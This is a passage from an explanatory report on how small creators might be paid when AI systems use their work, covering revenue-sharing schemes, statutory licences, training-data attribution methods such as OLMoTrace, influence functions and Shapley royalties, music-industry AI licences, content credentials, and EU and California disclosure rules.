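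Agarwal and Sen's experiment supports them, because clicks recovered when the whole summary disappeared, and an opt-out leaves the summary in place. Regulators who want to restore the mechanic's visits would do better to consider limiting how much of the page Google's summary may occupy. That rule would be much more intrusive, since many people may like having the answer at the top, and the regulator would have to redesign a page that Google changes all the time.

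### Revenue sharing and marketplaces

Some AI companies have offered to share revenue with publishers without a regulator's order. In August 2025, Perplexity announced Comet Plus, a $5-a-month subscription, and promised 80% of the revenue to publishers whose pages subscribers visit or whose work its assistant uses. It initially set aside $42.5 million for these payments.

ProRata, a smaller company, runs an AI search engine called Gist and offers publishers half of the revenue. It divides this half according to its own estimate of how much each source contributed to an answer. In February 2026, Microsoft launched its Publisher Content Marketplace, where publishers state their terms and AI companies pay according to how much content they use. Microsoft also buys content there.

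| | Can small creators join? | Who sets the rate? | Who bears the administration costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Publishers can apply, but the first partners were large | Perplexity | Perplexity, from its 20% |
| ProRata | Yes, if ProRata gives them a contract | ProRata | ProRata, from its half |
| Microsoft | Open in principle to publishers of any size, but it began with large ones | Publishers propose terms and buyers can refuse | Unclear |

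Perplexity's percentage is generous, but the amount of money matters more. Each subscriber brings in $4 a month for publishers. If the assistant cites 400 pages a month for that subscriber and Perplexity divides the money equally among citations, each citation earns 1 cent. The mechanic would need 4,000 citations a month to earn her $40. Divided equally, the first $42.5 million would give 100 publishers $425,000 each, but a million websites would get $42.50 each.

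Half of the revenue from ProRata's search engine, Gist, is a good share, but Gist has very few users compared with Google or ChatGPT.

Microsoft's marketplace gives publishers the most say over price, but a buyer who finds the mechanic's price too high can still choose another cycling site, just as a crawler can. Small creators would probably do better there if they could join through an agent or a collective, which could also read the contracts and handle the accounts for them.

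All three schemes are voluntary. An AI company that expects to win in court or can get similar pages for free has no need to join any of them.

### A licence set by law

A statutory licence lets companies use people's work without asking, as long as they pay a rate set by a public body or court. The mechanic would lose the right to refuse, but she would no longer have to bargain. For any use the licence covered, an AI company would owe her money even if the magazine had a similar page.

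Cohen and Davies proposed a mandatory licence in their response to the CMA. They pointed to the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which let press publishers refuse the use of their work or charge for it, and argued that Google's bargaining power undermined this right. Events in France support their argument. The French competition authority fined Google €500 million in 2021 and €250 million in 2024 over its negotiations with publishers, so even a clear legal right took years of enforcement to bring in money.

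The CMA did not adopt the idea, because it considers copyright a matter for the government. In India, a government committee went further in December 2025, proposing that AI developers be allowed to train on any lawfully accessed work in return for royalties. A government-appointed body would set the rate, probably as a share of the developers' revenue, and a central organisation would collect and distribute the money.

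Music licensing in the United States shows what administering royalty payments involves. Since 2021, streaming services have paid the Mechanical Licensing Collective for a statutory licence to use songs. The services also cover the collective's costs, so songwriters receive the full royalty, but the collective can pay only the people it can identify. When it started, the services handed over $424 million in old royalties that they had been unable to match to their owners.

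That happened with songs, which usually have a title and a known writer. Web pages would be much harder. The organisation would have to decide who wrote an unsigned article, and whether the money for the cable-tie method should go to the mechanic, the magazine, or a site that copied her text. If people had to register their own work, many small creators would never hear about it, and dishonest people would register work that wasn't theirs.

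### A billion dollars, divided

Suppose a government made AI companies pay $1 billion a year into a fund, and the fund split the money equally among 100 million works. Each work would earn $10. If the fund kept 15% for administration, that would fall to $8.50.

The $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement paid over $3,000 a book because its rules excluded almost everyone. A fund that paid $3,000 for each of 100 million works would need $300 billion. It is therefore hard to include all small creators and pay each of them well.

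There could easily be more than 100 million works, since the web has billions of pages. With 10 billion, each would earn 10 cents. An equal payment per page would also reward people for inflating their page counts. The mechanic could split her article into ten short ones and earn ten times as much, and someone could use an AI model to publish a million worthless pages and collect $100,000.

Small payments can also cost more to make than they are worth. In 2024 Spotify stopped paying royalties for recordings with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous year. It said the sums were tiny and often never reached the artists, because distributors set minimum withdrawals and banks charged fees. A fund for AI royalties would probably need a similar threshold, and most of the people below it would be small creators.

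An equal split might still suit someone with many works. If the mechanic had written 60 articles, $10 each would bring her $600 a year, more than the $480 in lost visits. But she would get the same amount if no AI system had ever used her articles. To pay her for her influence on AI answers, the fund would need a way to measure it.

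## Tracing output to its sources and paying by contribution

The influence of the mechanic's articles is hardest to measure when a model has learned them in training. Training-data attribution is the task of estimating which training works an output came from, or how much each contributed. Wührl and colleagues describe it as "still largely unsolved".

### Searching for matching words

One approach is to search the training data for the answer's exact words. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, offers a tool that does this for its OLMo language models, whose training data it publishes. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

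Reading all that text for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses an index that works rather like a dictionary. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that starts there. Suppose OLMo writes "two cable ties on a fork". The tool finds where those words would belong in the list:

- two cable ties hold the lamp
- **two cable ties on a fork**
- two cable ties on the frame

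The longest match must be with one of the two neighbours, because any text that shared more words would be closer in the list. Here the match is "two cable ties on". The tool does one such lookup for each token in the answer, all at the same time, and then takes these steps:

1. It keeps only the longest matches, and stops each one at the end of a sentence.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest results, which are usually long or contain unusual words. It keeps about one match for every 20 tokens in the answer.
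3. It fetches up to ten documents for each match.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words fit the question and answer as a whole.

Liu and colleagues tried tracing answers to their sources in 98 conversations. The search took an average of 4.46 seconds for answers that averaged 458 tokens. GPT-4o then rated the documents for relevance from 0 to 3. The top document for each answer averaged 1.82, and the top five averaged 1.50.

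In one sample, OLMo wrote a story in the style of J. R. R. Tolkien that included the words "I'm going on an adventure". The tool matched this phrase to fan fiction about hobbits. But Bilbo Baggins says the line in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so a royalty based on the match might go to a fan who had borrowed the line.

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output. A phrase such as "turn the spoke a quarter turn" could come from many pages. Still, most of the web documents include the original page's address. If OLMo repeated one of her more distinctive sentences, a reader could find her website.

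Paraphrases cause the opposite error, because the tool misses a source whose words have changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code whose variables the researchers had renamed. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that appeared in many documents, so the true source no longer ranked first. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method, although it did better on passages of seven tokens.

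Any AI company could run a search like this on its own training data, but the search would miss an answer that explained the mechanic's method in different words.

### Estimating influence

To detect influence without matching words, researchers can ask how the output would change if the model had never seen a particular work. Suppose a model gives a 3% probability to an answer about cable ties. Its developer retrains it without the mechanic's article, and the probability falls to 1%. The article tripled the chance of that answer, whether or not the article and the answer share a sentence.

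Nobody can afford to retrain a large model for every document. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model instead. For a document *z* and an output *q*, the estimated effect of *z* on the log-probability of *q* is proportional to:

g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the direction in which training on the document pushes the model's weights, and g(q) is the direction that would make the output more likely. If the two directions are similar, the document made the output more likely. H, the Hessian, is a table that describes how strongly the rest of the training data counteracts each push. It has an entry for every pair of weights, which would be about 10²¹ entries for the largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion weights, so every practical method approximates it.

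These approximations are not yet good enough to divide money among individual authors. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested several of them on the main stage of language model training. The documents they picked out were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or feature in question. For an answer about cable ties, such a method might pick out pages about bicycle wheels that never mention cable ties. The results also varied with the size of the model, the type of question and the approximation.

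*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a standard keyword-search formula that predates modern chatbots beats influence methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. The most direct way to settle such disagreements is to retrain models on different parts of the data and compare the results with the estimates, but *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, points out that this takes a lot of computation.

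Disagreements between attribution methods also let people cheat. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that best supports their claim. An AI company could choose the one that gives the smallest shares to the authors who charge the most. A licence should therefore name the method before anyone sees the results.

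Even a perfect estimate of this kind could be unfair to the mechanic. If ten cycling blogs have retold her method, removing her article would barely change the model's answer, so her measured influence would be close to zero. The same would be true of each blog. The mechanic and the blogs would all earn almost nothing, even though the model needed at least one of their pages to learn the method.

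### A royalty for each source

In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose measuring what each source adds to every possible combination of the others and paying its owner according to the average. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced this way of dividing a joint gain in 1953.

First, they need to know what each combination of sources is worth. They take an output that a user has chosen and ask how much more likely a model would be to produce it after training on those sources than after training on public-domain material alone. The value of a combination *S* is the logarithm of that ratio:

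v(S) = log [probability with *S* ÷ probability with public-domain material only]

With *n* sources, the Shapley value of source *i* is then:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every combination *S* that leaves out source *i*, and |S| is the number of sources in it. If the sources joined the training data one at a time, and each got credit for the value it added when it joined, a source's Shapley value would be its average credit over all possible orders. Its share of the royalties is its Shapley value divided by the total for all sources, with negative values counted as zero.

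Suppose an answer about wheels draws on three sources. A is a large repair encyclopedia, B is the mechanic's website, and C is the cycling magazine that summarised her article:

| Sources in the training data | Value |
|---|---|
| A | 60 |
| B | 10 |
| C | 10 |
| A and B | 66 |
| A and C | 66 |
| B and C | 18 |
| A, B and C | 70 |

The three sources can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
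|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 6 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 4 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 56 | 10 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 52 | 10 | 8 |
| C, A, B | 56 | 4 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 52 | 8 | 10 |
| **Average** | **56** | **7** | **7** |

The mechanic's website is worth 10 by itself but adds only 4 when the other two sources are already there, because the sources share some of the same information. Her average is 7. If a user paid $1 for the answer and the AI company passed on half, the encyclopedia would get 40 cents, and the mechanic and the magazine 5 cents each.

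If the fund instead measured only what the answer would lose without each source, the sources would get 52, 4 and 4 points. That totals 60, so 10 points of value would go uncredited.

Wang and colleagues also suggest setting the AI company's share by treating the company as one more contributor, without which the data would be worth nothing. In this example, the company would get 36.7 of the 70 points, or about 52%.

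### Niche works and their substitutes

The formula pays a niche work well when nothing else can replace it. If an answer is worth 40 points, all from the cable-tie method, and only the mechanic's article explains that method, she gets all 40. If the magazine explains it equally well, each gets 20. If twenty other websites explain it equally well, she gets 1.9.

With Shapley royalties, websites that explain the same method at least share its value, whereas they would undercut one another if they charged crawlers. But even the full 40 points will bring in little money if hardly anyone asks about cable ties.

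The magazine gets the same 20 points as the mechanic, although it learned the method from her. The formula measures how useful each source was to the model, not who had the idea first. A fund could correct for this by giving a larger share to the earliest source, but then it would have to settle disputes about dates.

People could also cheat by making copies, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If the magazine published its summary on three websites and registered each under a separate owner, four equal sources would share the 40 points. The magazine would collect 30 of them, and the mechanic's share would fall from 20 to 10.

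Scale is a bigger problem, because an exact calculation needs a model for every combination of sources, which means eight models for three sources and over a billion for thirty. Wang and colleagues tested the method with four painters, four company logos and five large collections of text, and they expect it to work best with a handful of copyright owners. They say payments to very small sources would be minimal, and possibly unreliable because chance affects how each training run turns out. The mechanic, for example, could earn a few cents after one run and nothing after the next.

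She might do better in a group. If 5,000 cycling writers registered as one source, the fund could measure their combined contribution more reliably, and the group could divide the money by a simpler rule.

The experiments mostly gave sensible results. When the output was a painting in one artist's style, that artist got the largest share. For a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts scored highest, a collection of full medical papers also scored well, and a collection of European Parliament documents scored below zero.

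The results were less convincing when none of the owners had contributed much. For logos of Coca-Cola and DHL, which were not in any owner's collection, the formula divided the royalties almost equally among Google, Starbucks, Sprite and Vodafone. Wang and colleagues find the equal split reassuring because it favours nobody, but it also means that owners are paid even when none of them deserves it. A fairer scheme would pay less in total for outputs that owed little to the registered works.

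### What music schemes measure and pay

The music industry has gone further than others in trying to pay by contribution, partly because organisations such as ASCAP already collect and divide royalties. In Venable's *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026), a lawyer argues that attribution doesn't have to be certain and "need only be fit-for-purpose". The article points out that existing royalties for public performances also rely on samples and negotiated rules.

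In September 2025 the Swedish music rights society STIM announced what it called the world's first licence of this kind. Desmarais (2025) reports that the first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users generate songs with AI. Another company, Sureel, estimates which human works influenced each generated song.

STIM splits payments for training equally among all the works in the licence, and divides payments for the generated music according to Sureel's attribution estimates. If the estimates aren't reliable enough, STIM will use a substitute based on how the AI service used the works in training. It calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and initially asks for monthly reports to evaluate the technology.

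The equal payment suits obscure songwriters, who get as much for a song as stars do, while payment by influence would suit those whose style many users ask for. But most of STIM's 100,000 members can't yet join, because STIM limits the licence to rights holders it has specifically consulted, according to its *What should I do if I want my music to be included*.

The licence also cannot help musicians whose work other companies have already used to train their models. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* explains that an AI company must build Sureel's technology into the training process, and that the makers of Suno and Udio, two popular music generators, did not do so. The paper found no examples of payments so far.

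These are the terms of some other schemes:

| Scheme | What decides a musician's share | Who can take part | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIM and Sureel | Number of works for training, estimated influence for output | Selected Swedish rights holders | No published amounts |
| SOCAN and Musical AI | Estimated influence, separately for recordings and compositions | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |
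| Symphonic | Depends on the deal | Artists who enrol their whole account | 80% of the net revenue it collects |
| LANDR | Contribution to the dataset | Independent artists who use its distribution service | 25% of net licensing revenue |

SOCAN, Canada's largest music rights organisation, announced in July 2026 that it would explore Musical AI's technology. Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) stresses that this does not create a royalty system. Separating recordings from compositions matters because different people often own them. If an AI song borrows a singer's sound but not the tune, the songwriter may have no claim.

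Symphonic, which distributes independent musicians' recordings to streaming services, has the highest percentage in the table. But Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) found no guaranteed minimum, and artists cannot freely leave the programme during their distribution agreement. Symphonic (2026) tells artists that it may be impossible to undo the use of their music in training. In November it made a deal with Sonilo, a start-up that generates soundtracks, but did not disclose the price or how many artists had joined.

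LANDR, another distributor, pays musicians for what they contribute to a dataset, so it doesn't need to trace each generated song. Sound On Sound's *LANDR expand Fair Trade AI programme* reports that LANDR raised the artists' share of net licensing revenue from 20% to 25%. According to AudioTechnology's *Next Phase for Fair AI* (2026), more than 30,000 artists had joined by July 2026, when LANDR planned to make its first payments. Neither article gives the size of the payments, but if net licensing revenue were $1 million, 30,000 artists would share $250,000, or about $8 each on average.

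Larger catalogues can earn much more. SourceAudio, which licenses music to AI companies, says some catalogues make over $100,000 a year from such deals. This is the company's own figure, and a catalogue can contain thousands of tracks.

Researchers at Sony have tried measuring influence by making a music model unlearn a song it has generated, then checking which training songs it has become worse at predicting. Within the model, those songs probably had the most in common with the generated one. This method takes much less computing than removing each training song in turn, but it requires access to the model and its training data, so an outside musician cannot use it to check Suno.

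### Who does the measuring

STIM's AI music licence requires "neutral, third-party attribution technology" to trace the music, with Sureel as the preferred provider, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sweden’s STIM has launched the ‘world’s first AI license for music’*. In June 2026, Warner Music Group, one of the world's three largest music companies, announced an agreement to buy Sureel (Warner Music Group, 2026).

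Sureel will keep operating as an independent platform, according to *華納音樂買下Sureel，強化AI時代音樂版權追蹤* (陳, 2026). But when a generated song resembles both a Warner song and an independent musician's, a company owned by Warner will estimate how much each contributed. There is no evidence that Sureel has favoured Warner. STIM could guard against favouritism by having another provider analyse a sample of the same songs, or by testing Sureel on a small model trained with and without certain works.

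The article also cites Billboard's report that some researchers doubt anyone can measure one work's contribution to a model trained on tens of millions of works. The tests on language models support those doubts, though music models trained on a small, licensed catalogue should be easier to study.

Even accurate royalties would not tell listeners whose music influenced a song. STIM's *License for AI services* requires AI companies to report to STIM which works influenced a song and how much, but it lists no duty to name the musicians publicly. *AI-tribution* (Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows users the training songs most similar to the one they have generated, with information about the artists. The 26 people who tried it were overwhelmingly positive, and it encouraged them to explore the training music. The tool measures similarity rather than influence, so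 it would be a poor basis for payment, but for a musician who wants new listeners, being listed could be worth more than a royalty of a few cents.

### Signed records of who made a file

Tracing a work to a file does not help its author if the file does not include the author's name. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for recording who made a file and how. Users see these records under the name "content credentials".

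Suppose the mechanic photographs a wheel with a camera that supports the standard. The camera writes a record of when and how she took the picture. It also calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the image, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with software. If she crops the picture later, her editing program can record that change and sign again.

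The signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since. It does not prove that the signer took the picture. If the mechanic posts an unsigned photograph, someone else can copy it and sign the copy.

The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot leaves it out, and many websites drop it when they resize a picture. An invisible watermark can help software find the original record, but only if the watermark survives and someone has stored the record.

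Content credentials are lost in training because an image model learns from the pixels of the mechanic's photograph, not from the signed record attached to it. OpenAI attaches credentials to the images its models generate, but those credentials identify the AI tool, not the photographers whose pictures trained it.

Developers could make better use of the records by saving each creator's name before training. Then a search or an influence estimate that pointed to the mechanic's photograph would also return her name. Venable similarly argues that people should record this information for music early instead of reconstructing it after a release. Venable adds that C2PA by itself does not solve AI attribution.

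### What companies must disclose

All these methods except content credentials require access to the training data, which most AI companies keep secret. The European Union and California now require them to disclose some information about it, but not enough to help most small creators.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of the training content. The rule has covered new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. On the official form, they must name large public datasets and list the websites that supplied the most data. A big company must list the top 10% of the domains it collected from, and a small one the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The mechanic's site, with its 60 articles, may well be too small to be listed.

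The names of the datasets could help her more. Many developers have used Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages with an index that anyone can search by website. If a summary lists Common Crawl and the index contains her article, the developer probably had a copy of it. She still wouldn't know whether the developer filtered it out before training.

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate amount of data, and whether any of it is copyrighted or licensed. But nearly every recent article on the web is copyrighted, so the mechanic learns very little when a company discloses that it used copyrighted text.

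Neither law obliges a company to tell her whether it used a particular article. Musicians have learned more from a journalist. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) describes how Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* built search tools for AI training datasets, which helped the singer SZA and others find their own work. Suno had already acknowledged in a court filing that it trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. A musician with songs online can reasonably assume that Suno used them, but the admission doesn't show how much any one song contributed.
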